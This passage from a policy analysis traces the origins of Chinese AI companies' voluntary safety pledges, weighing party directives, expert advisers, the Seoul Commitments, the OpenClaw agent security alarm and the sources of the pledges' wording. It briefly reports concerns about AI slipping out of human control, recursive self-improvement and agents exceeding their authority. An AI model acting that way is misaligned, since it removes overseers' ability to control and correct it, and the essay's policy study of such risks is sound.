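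The same episode also shows that the foreign pledge achieved little in China by itself. One Chinese company signed when foreign organisers asked, and 17 signed when CAICT asked seven months later. CAICT's easier terms and the plenum decision in between may explain some of the difference. But MiniMax and 01.AI accepted the stricter Seoul terms within weeks of signing the Chinese ones, so the terms were probably not the main obstacle for them. An invitation from a ministry's think tank may have mattered more, either because it was harder to refuse or because it showed companies that safety pledges had official approval.

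## The case that Chinese experts and think tanks shaped both

Foreign pledges could influence CAICT only through people in China who read them and thought them worth adapting. Some of these people also advise ministries, and the head of CAICT has lectured to the Politburo. The same fairly small group of scholars and think-tank staff might therefore have helped both to get AI safety into the Third Plenum decision and to write the company pledges. If so, the two texts overlap because the same people worked on both, and the directive explains less about the pledges than its date suggests.

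### How ideas reach the regulators

The best evidence that Chinese experts influence AI policy comes from rules that are older than the pledges. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) studied the origins of the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in news and shopping apps, and the 2022 rules on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated text, images, sound and video. He found that Xi and other top leaders sometimes set priorities but were not the main people shaping the rules.

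Sheehan describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. Events create a problem, and party ideology and Xi's views determine how officials understand it. Scholars, journalists, think tanks and companies then argue about solutions in what Sheehan calls the "world of ideas", and ministries turn some of their proposals into rules. In practice, proposals move back and forth between the layers.

Regulators need outsiders partly because they know less about the technology. Sheehan cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that staff of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain algorithms to CAC officials at a meeting. More than 100 experts may advise on a single rule, and the CAC sometimes asks them to draft parts of it. Outsiders have continued to contribute. Sheehan and Singer found that research labs, universities and companies all contributed to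 the 2025 version of TC260's safety framework.

The term "deep synthesis" came from Tencent. In May 2020 the company's in-house think tank argued in a report that "deepfake" was unscientific and gave AI-generated media a bad name. It proposed "deep synthesis" instead, which had never appeared in Chinese state media. That December, the party's Central Committee called for regulation of "deepfakes". When the CAC published its draft rules in January 2022, it used Tencent's term, with a similarly broad definition.

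Tencent's vocabulary replaced the Central Committee's, although Sheehan could not establish how. Tencent may have regretted part of the result, because the broader definition brought many more kinds of AI-generated content under the rules.

Scholars and journalists had a more direct effect on the recommendation rules. In September 2020 a magazine article, which drew heavily on research by Chinese sociologists, described how delivery apps' algorithms pushed riders to run red lights and drive against traffic. Advisers who helped draft the rules told Sheehan that they included protections for workers because of the public outcry over the article.

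The CAC was working on algorithms and deepfakes before the Central Committee's December 2020 document listed them as subjects for regulation, and Sheehan credits the CAC with getting them onto that list. Read alone, the published documents give the misleading impression that the party ordered the rules and the CAC obeyed. The Third Plenum's clause on AI safety could have a similar history, since CAICT and others were already working on the subject in 2023, but nobody has traced the clause's origins as Sheehan traced those of the earlier rules.

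### AIIA's first pledges

AIIA also helped prepare the earlier rules. In early 2019 the CAC asked it to set up a committee on AI and online content. CAICT led the committee with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The committee held workshops with scholars and platform companies and drafted a self-discipline pledge on recommendation algorithms, under which companies would promise to protect users' data, respect their right to choose, and "spread a positive and healthy online culture".

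The committee also wrote technical requirements for recommendation systems, and by 2020 AIIA was using them to certify news apps. Its work on deepfakes was at an earlier stage. It collected examples of the technology from companies and began developing ways to detect fakes.

Singer says this work was the foundation for the later rules on algorithms and deepfakes, and he thinks the December 2024 pledge could foreshadow regulation in the same way. Sheehan, more cautiously, describes the committee's output on recommendation algorithms as a "rough sketch" of the coming rules, and its meetings as a chance for the CAC to learn. Sheehan's account seems more accurate, because important parts of the final rules came from elsewhere, including the protections for delivery workers.

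A regulator commissioned the 2019 pledge, so it didn't start with the experts either, but CAICT and its partners supplied the content. If the December 2024 pledge came about in the same way, MIIT or another agency would have asked for something on safety, and CAICT's staff would have decided most of the pledge's content.

On 31 May 2019, AIIA published a draft of what seems to be a separate, more general pledge. Singer's account may combine the two. The draft, in New America's *Translation* (2019), has 18 articles, mostly about ethical principles such as fairness, privacy and transparency. Under the fifth, signatories would assess the risks of their systems and ensure that people could promptly take over, to avoid the effects of "loss of system control".

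AIIA proposed in 2019 that companies guard against loss of control, five years before the Seoul Commitments and seven years before Xi is known to have raised that risk about AI specifically. The drafters were probably thinking more of malfunctioning machines than of models that resist their developers, but they took up the subject without prompting from a plenum decision or a foreign summit.

Shi Lin, a director at CAICT, led the 2019 committee and then became head of AIIA's safety and security governance committee, which Sheehan dates to September 2023, slightly earlier than other accounts do. That committee existed well before the plenum and would have been the natural body to draft the December 2024 pledge, but no source confirms that it did.

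### Who briefed the Politburo

Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured at the Politburo's study session on AI in April 2025. In 1986 he co-founded a research institute that Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* calls China's first dedicated to AI. He later started a well-known competition for self-driving vehicles.

Zheng's opinions were hard to predict from his field, computer vision. Toner had taken the choice of a specialist in that field as a sign of continuity. But Concordia AI reported that three months later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Zheng warned that people could lose control of AI through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

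Zheng may have given the Politburo the same warning in April. According to Xinhua, he "put forth suggestions for work", but the readout does not include them. Xi's paragraph on "unprecedented risks" would fit a lecture about loss of control, but if his staff had already written it, it would fit a lecture about chips and factories nearly as well.

Yu Xiaohui, CAICT's president, lectured in January 2026 on future industries, which include much more than AI. His recommendations are also unpublished, but he has said more in public about safety. Besides his July 2025 warning about weapons of mass destruction, he told a conference in March 2026 that AI companies should do more to secure their models and agents, according to GMT8 Press' *Yu Xiaohui, Dean of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology* (2026).

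CAICT itself was less worried about loss of control. In November 2025, two months before Yu's lecture, it published a safety report that ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. CAICT rated loss of control over AGI a "medium-low" priority because it thought this would be extremely serious but was unlikely soon, though it recommended monitoring the risk over the long term. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* called it surprising that the report did not discuss weapons of mass destruction, given Yu's earlier remarks.

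Xi, by contrast, mentioned technology slipping out of control in his speech at the January session. Either Yu gave the Politburo a stronger warning than his own institute had published, or Xi got the idea from someone else. The second seems slightly more likely, because Xi was talking about several technologies and "loss of control" was a common phrase by then.

Both lectures came after the Third Plenum decision and the first pledge, so neither could have influenced them. The Politburo's only earlier study session on AI was in 2018. If experts got AI safety into the plenum decision, they probably used a less visible route, such as internal reports or a ministry's comments on a draft.

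It is also unclear how much any lecturer can change the leaders' minds. EAI's *CCP Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (2020), a paper from a research institute at the National University of Singapore, concludes that under Xi the sessions have become more about "policy signalling" than learning. This fits ChinaTalk's account of party officials choosing the lecturer and rehearsing with him. If so, an invitation mainly shows that the leaders already liked the expert's views. But months of preparation would give the expert a lot of contact with the party's policy staff, which could matter more than the lecture.

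### Phrases that experts used first

If experts influenced the directives, some of the leaders' phrases should have appeared earlier in the experts' writing. In the clearest example, an advisory committee of the science ministry demanded human control of AI in its 2021 ethics guidelines, and Xi made the same demand in 2023. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) identifies the committee's chair as Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University who also advises the State Council. Xue has signed international statements on extreme AI risks, so he is a plausible channel between foreign scientists and Chinese officials.

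The same guidelines are weaker evidence for the origin of Xi's April 2025 call for monitoring, warning and emergency response. Wagner and Zhou pointed out parallels in the guidelines and in the February 2025 emergency plan, but they wrote for DigiChina that the exact phrase was new. Xi's speechwriters could have taken the mechanisms from almost any Chinese emergency plan without consulting an AI expert.

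Singer makes the bolder claim that Xi borrowed the idea of a "global public good", another phrase in the April readout, from international statements such as the 2024 Venice statement. That statement came out of a series of meetings between Chinese and foreign scientists. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, is one of the main organisers.

The phrase may have been in use in China before the scientists met in Venice. Xue led the drafting of a report on AI safety as a global public good, which several Chinese institutions published in July 2024, two months before the meeting. CISS, a Tsinghua centre led by the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, now presents the idea as China's own position.

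Xue and his colleagues had argued that AI *safety* was a public good, but Xi said that AI itself could be one, and went on to talk about helping poorer countries develop their technology. Kevin Neville, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, thought the phrase fitted China's broader diplomacy, which is a simpler explanation than Xi's speechwriters borrowing it from the scientists in Venice.

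Other phrases seem to have passed from the leadership to the experts. The Politburo asked for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI in October 2018. The following year, AIIA's draft pledge and an expert committee's governance principles, which DigiChina translated, both included a principle called "secure/safe and controllable". The experts may have been using the leadership's language, as most people writing for Chinese officials would. A phrase that appears first in an expert text is therefore useful evidence of expert influence only if it is distinctive, and few of these phrases are.

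### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which released the July 2025 framework, is a better example of experts getting something they wanted. Concordia AI lists the association's founders as Tsinghua, Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, the Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai AI Lab, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, CAICT and a second think tank under MIIT.

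Drawing on dozens of interviews, Singer and his two co-authors attribute the association to a few well-connected people, including Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng Yi, a professor at the Institute of Automation. These experts had warned about severe AI risks for years. At a Shanghai conference in July 2024, two weeks before the plenum decision, Yao said of humanity, "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

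The experts became interested in a Chinese AI safety institute after Britain and the United States announced their own in November 2023. In June 2024, several Chinese speakers at a Beijing conference publicly supported the idea. Some people took the plenum decision in July as a sign that the leaders might support work on the most advanced AI. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up organisations that might become the national institute. In September, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that named a Chinese research network on AI development and safety. CnAISDA appeared in Paris in February 2025.

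So the experts had the idea before the plenum, but the plenum's decision probably made it easier to carry out. A directive could have helped the company pledge similarly.

Fu wrote that CnAISDA was "established with government support" but did not name an agency. Singer and colleagues suggested that the agency might be the National Development and Reform Commission, which fits the confirmation one of its officials later gave.

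In their view, the state backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted China to take part in international discussions of AI. The association made this possible without imposing safety tests on Chinese developers, and its loose structure spared the government from choosing between competing institutes. The founders put "development" before "safety" in the Chinese name and reversed the order in English. This reading is convincing and suggests that the experts succeeded because their plan required little of the government and was useful to its diplomats.

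The founding document also differs between languages, with early warning thresholds only in the English version. In the Chinese version, the founders ask only for early warnings about AI systems that could be catastrophic, which is closer to both what Xi asked for two months later and the company pledge.

Singer and colleagues count the December 2024 pledge as another success for this group of experts, but that may give the group too much credit. CAICT, which belongs to CnAISDA, wrote the pledge, but Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng are not known to have worked on it, and CnAISDA launched only after the companies had signed.

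The scientists and the companies have had other contacts. The World Internet Conference (2026) brought Xue together with executives from 360 and Qi An-Xin, which both signed the pledge, at a March 2026 meeting on AI safety that Zeng chaired. Companies could hear about severe AI risks at meetings like this without a party directive. But this meeting took place more than a year after the pledge, so it shows only that such a channel exists.

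### Did the leaders choose or did the experts write?

People who think party directives drove the pledges can accept nearly all of this. They would say that experts offer Chinese leaders many ideas, but the leaders decide which become policy, so an adviser whose proposal succeeds only when it suits the leadership is not really the cause of the result. AIIA is also a weak example of influence from below, because Luong and Arnold found a strong state presence in its leadership.

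Leaders have not adopted some experts' proposals, which supports this reply. In late 2025 Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued that the State Council should have the legal power to suspend the development or use of extremely dangerous AI. No top leader is known to have endorsed the idea.

That November, about 40 Chinese and foreign experts proposed international emergency procedures that could include halting a model's deployment. They published the proposal through the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. But Concordia AI found that the official accounts of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety.

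China's leaders have taken up monitoring, warning and emergency response, but not these proposals for stopping AI development or deployment. The company pledge also leaves them out. This is some evidence that the same factor kept them out of both, and the most obvious candidate is the leadership's wish for economic growth. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that AI policy has swung between control and growth since 2017, depending on how leaders see China's technology and economy. If so, expert advice that fails one year could succeed a few years later.

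However, leaders can only choose from what somebody has proposed, and they leave most of the detail to others. The Central Committee did not ask for protections for delivery riders or for the term "deep synthesis", yet both ended up in the rules. Similarly, the plenum may have led to a pledge on AI safety, and CAICT's staff may have decided that it should cover red-teaming and open-source models.

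To show that experts wrote the plenum clause, a researcher would need something like a CAICT or Tsinghua submission from before July 2024 that proposed an AI safety supervision system in similar words. For the pledge, dated drafts would be the most useful evidence. If CAICT had a full draft before the plenum, the directive could explain at most the launch and the number of signatures. A request from MIIT in the autumn of 2024 would suggest that the directive played a larger role, especially if CAICT had offered several projects and the ministry had picked this one because of the plenum.

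No such drafts or requests are known to be public. Interviews might be the quickest way to find out, since advisers told Sheehan where parts of the earlier rules came from.

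## Does the timing fit the directives?

AIIA announced the AI Safety Commitments on 24 December 2024. The date fits a response to the Third Plenum decision, an adaptation of the Seoul Commitments, and preparation for the Paris summit about equally well. The party had published the plenum decision 156 days earlier, which is enough time for a ministry's think tank to act on it. The Seoul Commitments had come out 217 days earlier, which is enough time to adapt a foreign text. The Paris summit opened 48 days later, so this was also a sensible time to release something that Chinese delegates could mention there.

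The table gives a longer series of dates, which might be more informative. Its last column shows the number of days since the most recent of five directives: the plenum decision, the "safer China" session, the 2025 study session on AI, the 15th Five-Year Plan and Xi's speech to the World AI Conference.

| Date | Event | Kind | Days since the latest directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | TC260 security document for generative AI | Earlier work | |
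| April 2024 | AIIA safety benchmark | Earlier work | |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Commitments; Zhipu signs | Summit | |
| 21 July 2024 | Third Plenum decision published | Directive | |
| 24 December 2024 | AI Safety Commitments | Pledge | 156 |
| 10 February 2025 | Paris summit opens | Summit | |
| 28 February 2025 | "Safer China" study session | Directive | |
| 25 April 2025 | Study session on AI | Directive | |
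| 26 July 2025 | Expanded framework, no known signatories | Pledge | 92 |
| 30 January 2026 | Xi mentions technology out of control, in a closed session | Unpublished until June | |
| Early February 2026 | AIIA agent safety commitments | Pledge | About 285 |
| 5 February 2026 | First official OpenClaw warning | Incident | |
| 21 February 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | Summit | |
| 10–13 March 2026 | Run of OpenClaw warnings | Incident | |
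| 13 March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | Directive | |
| 13 July 2026 | Agent privacy pact | Pledge | 122 |
| 17 July 2026 | Xi's World AI Conference speech | Directive | |
| 4 November 2026 | Agent development pact | Pledge | 110 |

### How often a random date would follow a directive

Four of the five pledges came within 180 days after a directive. This is weak evidence of a pattern, because many other days also fall within 180 days after a directive.

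There are 868 days from 21 July 2024 to 6 December 2026. The six months after the plenum decision account for 180 of them. The windows after the two sessions of early 2025 overlap and together cover 236 days. The windows after the five-year plan and Xi's speech also overlap, and cover 268 days up to 6 December. The total is 684 days, or 79 per cent. Pledge dates chosen at random would therefore fall in the six months after a directive about four times in five, the same rate as the real pledges.

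A 60-day window is a stricter test. The same five directives then cover 296 days, or 34 per cent of the period, and none of the five pledges falls within those days. If the pledges were dated at random, we would expect one or two to fall inside, though all five would fall outside about one time in eight. So there is no sign that the companies responded quickly to the leaders' statements.

The timing could still fit a slow response to the directives. CAICT had to draft a text and then get 17 companies to agree to it, which might easily take four or five months. But if a gap that long counts as a fit, almost any other promise would fit too.

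The result also depends on which directives are counted. Adding Xi's closed remarks of 30 January 2026 puts the February agent pledge only days after a directive, but it also raises the share of days that fall within the wide window to 84 per cent, and within the narrow one to 39 per cent. Timing is weaker evidence of a link when leaders mention AI safety often, because a pledge is then more likely to follow a mention by chance.

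The same crude count fits the summits slightly better than the directives. Two of the four pledges that companies signed came in the 60 days before the Paris summit or the New Delhi declaration, and those two windows cover only 14 per cent of the period. The declaration is a non-binding text that China and 85 other countries backed, according to TRT World's *Nations call for trustworthy, secure AI in New Delhi declaration* (2026). But the pattern in the timing rests on two cases and was found after looking at the dates, and there is no record of anyone taking the February pledge to New Delhi.

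The conference calendar probably mainly explains the exact dates of the July 2025 framework and the last two agent pacts, because all three came out at annual conferences. Xi also gave his July 2026 speech at one of these conferences, so directives and pledges would tend to cluster in July even if neither affected the other.

### Safety work before the plenum

Quite a lot of Chinese work on AI safety also predates the July 2024 plenum, which suggests the plenum did not start it.

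CAICT wrote about humans losing control of large models in November 2023. TC260's security document of February 2024 dealt mostly with political content, discrimination and commercial violations, but it also mentioned long-term risks such as models that copy themselves. According to Concordia AI, AIIA's benchmark of April 2024 tested models on ethics, data security and content, with a few questions closer to frontier safety, such as ones on hazardous chemicals and on whether a model showed hostility to humanity. Zhipu signed the Seoul safety commitments in May.

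Company leaders also discussed the risks of AI at a Beijing conference in June 2024. The head of Baichuan compared AGI to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction, and the head of Moonshot raised the possibility that a model could have its own intentions. Neither company signed the December pledge, so a leader's concern was not enough to make a company sign.

The most useful figures on timing come from research papers. Concordia AI counted about seven Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety in 2023 and 18 a month in 2024. The rate was steady through 2024, with no jump after the plenum, and Concordia AI linked the earlier rise to the period after ChatGPT's release. Papers take months to write, so a response to the plenum might have appeared only in 2025, but researchers' interest had clearly grown before the plenum took place.

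This counts somewhat against the directive as an explanation, because it shows that the organisers had the staff, the committee and the interest to produce a pledge before July 2024. But it doesn't show that they were about to produce one. AIIA began setting up its safety committee in December 2023 and could have launched a company pledge at any time in the next seven months, but it launched a benchmark instead. Something probably changed in the middle of 2024, but the Seoul summit and the plenum were only 61 days apart, so it is hard to separate their effects by timing alone.

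The April 2024 work might also not be fully independent of the plenum, because officials who commented on drafts of the decision could have known about the AI clause before it was public. Such a link is much less plausible for the February document, and even less so for CAICT's 2023 report.

### The OpenClaw alarm

OpenClaw is an obvious alternative to the directives as the trigger for the 2026 agent pledges. This free, open-source program connects a language model to a user's computer and messaging accounts and lets the model act through them, including by running commands, opening files and controlling a web browser. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, introduced it in November 2025, and CGTN (2026) reported that the program drew two million visitors in a single week. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu soon rented out servers on which customers could run it.

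On 5 February 2026, MIIT warned through its vulnerability database that OpenClaw's default settings, or careless changes to them, could expose users to cyberattacks and data leaks. The software ran continuously, made its own decisions and had access to other systems, so an attacker who took it over could do a lot of damage. The same week, the security company Wiz said that Moltbook, a social network for OpenClaw agents, had exposed private data on thousands of people.

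The warning did little to slow adoption. By March individuals, companies and local governments were installing the program, and MLex's *China's OpenClaw frenzy draws security warnings amid nationwide uptake* (2026) described the next round of warnings as an attempt to cool the frenzy. *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw* (Jiang, 2026) reports that on the evening of 10 March the national cybersecurity emergency team called the program's default security settings "extremely fragile".

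A day later, MIIT's database issued "six dos and six don'ts". According to Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026), they included using official updates, limiting the program's exposure to the internet and giving it no more access than a task needs. AIIA published its own risk notice on 12 March, and a national cybersecurity notification centre followed on 13 March. Soon afterwards, the Ministry of State Security published its guide, the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after the program's logo. Concordia AI noted that the phrase passed a million views on one social network.

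AIIA's safety governance committee then wrote a longer deployment guide with CAICT and seven companies, published under the alliance's Chinese name, 中国人工智能产业发展联盟 (2026). The committee advised users to require human approval before an agent deletes important files, moves money or sends out sensitive data. It also called for a designated administrator who could shut an agent down, and for users to keep activity logs for at least six months. It said providers should report vulnerabilities to MIIT.

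Six of the seven companies had signed the December 2024 pledge, and StepFun had not. The guide's reference list contains three OpenClaw warnings from March 2026 and no party documents. The preface mentions "new quality productive forces", one of the leadership's favourite economic phrases, but the practical advice comes from the OpenClaw incident.

AIIA's notice came two days after the emergency team's alert and 35 days after the first official warning. The alliance can move fast when it has a concrete problem and regulators are already alarmed. The pledge took much longer, coming 156 days after the plenum, though the comparison is a bit unfair because a notice is easier to write than a pledge that companies must sign.

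TC260 also set up a working group on AI safety on 20 March, under Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab, and drafted a practice guide for OpenClaw users. It then published a 90-page report on agents that listed 11 threats and proposed eight new standards. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes this as a move from one-off warnings towards systematic governance.

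### Does OpenClaw explain the agent pacts?

The alarm came too late to explain the pledge from early February, and AIIA and CAICT had been holding workshops on agent safety since late 2024. An earlier Chinese dispute over the first smartphone with an AI agent built into its operating system fits the date better. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) places that dispute about three months before the OpenClaw excitement, but no source connects the phone to the pledge.

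MIIT also gave an official prompt that week when it called for industry self-regulation at AIIA's plenary meeting on 3 February. Yu Xiaohui made self-regulation one of the alliance's five tasks for 2026. SESEC listed the meeting's products without mentioning the agent pledge, so the pledge may have been separate from the meeting.

OpenClaw is a more plausible influence on the July privacy pact, since the warnings had made data leaks by agents a national topic. But according to 凤凰网科技's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 连尚集团等31家企业为首批签署方* (2026), the pact was also meant to fill a gap in the rules on agents and respond to the 15th Five-Year Plan's call for safe and controllable AI.

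This is the closest any of the pledges comes to a stated basis in a top-level directive. The evidence is fairly weak, because the line may be a publicist's or reporter's interpretation, and the article's headline promotes one signatory, Lianshang Group. A five-year plan also covers so much that companies can present almost any industry project as a response to it. The plan came out on 13 March, in the middle of the OpenClaw warnings, so the dates cannot separate the plan's influence from that of the warnings.

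The November pact has a clearer official origin. 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026), a news report based on CAICT's announcement, describes the pact as carrying out a task, "strengthen industry self-discipline", from the policy on agents that the CAC and other agencies issued in 2026. The China Federation of Internet Societies organised the drafting.

That is good evidence that government documents can produce company pledges, although this document came from regulators and dealt specifically with agents. It is also a little more significant now that CAICT didn't mention any instructions in December 2024. CAICT named its instructions in 2026, so it probably would have done the same in 2024 if a ministry had given it a similar public task.

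The pact's contents fit OpenClaw better than they fit Xi's July speech. ChinaTechNews listed only the pact's eight headings, which do not mention loss of control, but the text under the security heading mentions it. The newspaper Science and Technology Daily (2026) reported that the companies promised risk assessment, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, and reliable sources for the plug-ins and "skills" that agents install. The aim is to stop agents from exceeding their authority, leaking private data or even getting out of control (失控).

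Xi had used the same Chinese word 110 days earlier. But AIIA's OpenClaw guide had already used it several times that spring, mostly for hijacked agents and for errors that spread from one agent to another. The word could have come from Xi's January remarks, which Yu heard in person, but the guide was describing familiar security failures, so the word hardly had to come from a leader.

OpenClaw explains only part of the pact. Much of the text is about helping agents from different companies work together, which is industrial policy. Most likely, the regulators' policy gave the companies an occasion for the pact, OpenClaw made the security clauses more urgent, and the companies' commercial interest in connected agents explains much of the rest.

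For agents, the timing can also be misleading. On 28 July 2026, eleven days after Xi's speech, Xinhua reported that China's standards agency had approved work on a mandatory safety standard for agents that serve the public. But the project drew on earlier research at several standards bodies, with China Mobile among the lead drafters, so the speech cannot have started it.

### Better models as a common cause

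Leaders and companies might also have been reacting to the same thing. In DigiChina, Xiaomeng Lu attributed the change in the leaders' tone to Chinese models nearing the frontier. Part of her explanation is that a country wanting to lead on AI and sell it abroad has to show foreign audiences that it shares their worries.

Companies with foreign customers have a similar incentive. If Lu is right, directives could regularly come before pledges without causing any of them, because stronger models would be prompting both.

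Matt Sheehan, in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, also thought that the Chinese debate had changed "largely in response to the development of the technology", with some help from groups inside China that promoted the issue. When he asked people involved in TC260's framework of September 2025 about frontier safety, they said it was on the agenda but they did not yet know what they thought. This was nine months after the companies had signed. They would be unlikely to say this if the leadership had given clear instructions on the subject in 2024.

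Sheehan thought the biggest recent change was Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed governments in the spring of 2026. He had heard conflicting accounts of the reaction in Beijing, where some officials reportedly treated it as one more cybersecurity problem and others were badly shaken. Mythos came between the five-year plan and Xi's July speech, and might have influenced the speech. Moonshot timed the release of Kimi K3, a jump in Chinese capability, to coincide with the conference where Xi gave his warning.

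The argument works much better for 2026 than for December 2024. DeepSeek's reasoning model, which persuaded many foreigners that China had nearly caught up, came out about four weeks after the pledge. Progress in foreign models after ChatGPT can explain why Chinese researchers and think tanks were working on safety by then, but not why 17 companies signed the pledge that winter.

It also predicts that the developers with the strongest models would be the most eager to sign, but they have not been. Moonshot did not sign the first pledge. 快科技 named 17 of the companies behind the November pact, mostly internet platforms, phone makers and security companies. Neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek is among them, though the list may be missing one or two names.

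### Records that would settle it

Early drafts and records from inside the organisations would be more useful than more public dates of the same kind, which would add little. Some of the internal records may not be very secret. AIIA posts summaries of its plenary meetings on WeChat, and the February 2026 summary set out the alliance's tasks for the year. If a summary or committee minutes from before the party's July 2024 plenum listed a company safety pledge as a task, the pledge could not have originated with the plenum. A listing from before 21 May 2024 would also rule out the Seoul summit.

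The invitations to companies would be even better evidence, and each of the 17 signatories presumably received one. Invitations from June 2024 would point to the Seoul summit as the prompt. If CAICT sent them between August and October, the plenum would look more important, although Seoul would remain possible. Invitations from late November that mentioned Paris would suggest that the pledge was timed for the summit there. For the February 2026 pledge, a draft from before November 2025 would rule out OpenClaw as the prompt, and any draft from before 30 January would rule out Xi's remarks at the closed session.

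The most useful document would give a reason as well as a date, such as the letter in which CAICT told companies why it wanted them to sign.

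## Where the wording of the promises came from

Without CAICT's drafts or letters, the wording of the December 2024 pledge is some of the best evidence of its sources. Drafters who adapt an earlier text usually leave traces, such as an unusual phrase or the same items in the same order. The likely sources are the Seoul Commitments, party leaders' statements up to December 2024, and the rules and standards that Chinese companies already followed.

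The comparison is more reliable in Chinese, because translation can create or hide similarities. The July 2025 framework, which CAICT published in both languages, repeats the first five clauses almost unchanged, so its Chinese text is a good guide to the original December wording. CAICT rewrote the sixth clause in July, so the comparison for that clause relies on the English version of the December text.

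### The clauses and their closest sources

The table rates how closely each source matches each part of the pledge. The fourth column includes CAICT's own non-binding guidance to industry.

| Part of the pledge | Seoul Commitments | Party directives by December 2024 | Chinese rules, standards and guidance | Likeliest source and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble on AI's influence and risks | Weak | Close | Weak | Xi's 2023 Initiative: one long phrase is almost identical |
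| I. Safety leader and team | Close | None | Close | Cybersecurity Law: companies already had to name a responsible person |
| I. Risk baselines and risk management | Partial | None | Close | CAICT's risk guidance: it has the same steps |
| I. Precautions for open-source releases | None | None | Weak | CAICT or the companies: several signatories release open models |
| II. Red-teaming before release | Close | None | Partial | Seoul or the White House: the method's name is foreign |
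| II. Reliability in healthcare, finance and other fields | None | Weak | Partial | Chinese testing practice: it concentrates on ordinary use |
| III. Training and user data | Weak | Weak | Close | Chinese data and AI rules: most of these duties already existed |
| IV. Infrastructure monitoring and emergency response | Weak | Weak | Close | Cybersecurity Law: it has similar duties |
| V. Disclosure of capabilities, uses and limits | Close | None | Close | Mixed: the list looks foreign, the means of disclosure Chinese |
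| VI. Safety research and help with social problems | Close | Weak | Weak | Seoul or the White House: both pair the same two promises |
| VI. Risks of agents and robots | None | Weak | Partial | CAICT: it was already working on agent safety |

Party language is easiest to find in the preamble. It repeats a 20-character phrase (对经济社会发展和人类文明进步产生深远影响) from the version of Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative that China submitted to the United Nations, adding only the word "global". The preamble also pairs "high-level" security with "high-quality" development, as does the start of the plenum decision's national security section, but this pairing is too common to identify a source.

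The plenum's clause on AI safety oversight is 12 characters long (建立人工智能安全监管制度), the same number the pledge uses for open-source releases alone. An official could read the plenum's clause and decide that industry ought to promise something, but nobody could get red-teaming, data encryption or penetration tests from it. The plenum's decision could therefore have prompted the pledge without supplying its clauses. The person who orders a document is often not the person who writes it, so the lack of matching wording is almost no evidence of whether the decision did prompt the pledge.

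Xi's Initiative is a slightly more plausible source for the content. It calls for testing and assessment based on risk levels, and for developers to make their data more accurate. CAICT could reasonably have presented the second and third clauses as carrying this out, but it would still have needed another source for the methods.

### What probably came from abroad

Red-teaming is the clearest borrowing. The Chinese term, 红队测试, is a literal translation of the English one. In the Seoul text, which AGORA reproduces, companies agree to internal and external red-teaming for "severe and novel threats". Companies that sign the Chinese pledge agree to have specialist teams red-team a model before it is released or updated.

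CAICT seems to have changed the purpose as well. The Chinese clause's heading refers to improving a model's performance, safety and reliability, and the clause prioritizes how large models perform in fields such as education and law. It does not mention severe threats. Singer described both pledges as promising red-teaming to identify such threats, which is accurate for the Seoul pledge but overstates the Chinese one.

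The change fits how Chinese organisations usually test models. According to Concordia AI, CAICT observed in November 2025 that foreign safety tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. A drafter used to Chinese tests could easily have adopted a foreign method without keeping its original target.

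The transparency clause is harder to attribute. Signatories in Seoul agreed to report publicly on what their models can do, their limitations, and where it is appropriate to use them. The Chinese clause lists the same three items, as a model's functions, applicable fields and limitations (功能、适用领域以及局限性), which is probably not a coincidence.

But Chinese companies already had similar duties. The 2023 generative AI measures require providers to publish the intended users, occasions and uses of their services. TC260's security document of February 2024 adds that providers should disclose a service's limitations somewhere easy to find, such as the home page or service agreement. The pledge also lists service agreements as a place to disclose risks. CAICT probably combined a foreign list with a Chinese method of disclosure.

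In the sixth clause, the companies promise to research AI risks and to build systems that help with "the most pressing challenges faced by society". The Seoul list ends with the same two promises in the same order. This is good evidence of borrowing, because the second promise has little to do with safety and a Chinese drafter would have had no obvious reason to include it.

A few details in the Chinese promises are closer to the earlier American commitments than to the Seoul list. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies promise to help with "society's greatest challenges", while the Seoul text refers to the world's greatest challenges. They also promise research on bias and discrimination, a topic that appears in the Chinese clause but not in the Seoul list.

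This evidence is thin, since a translator could easily turn "the world" into "society", and bias was already a concern of Chinese regulators. But it suggests that Singer's claim that the Seoul Commitments directly inspired the Chinese text is a little too specific. The wording supports the broader claim that the Chinese text borrowed from a group of related foreign pledges, of which Seoul was the most recent.

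### What Chinese rules already required

The Chinese pledge has two clauses on data and infrastructure. On security, the Seoul Commitments mainly address the danger that outsiders or employees will steal unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Chinese text does not mention weights, but it commits companies to protecting training data, business secrets, users' uploaded files, and the hardware and software on which a model runs.

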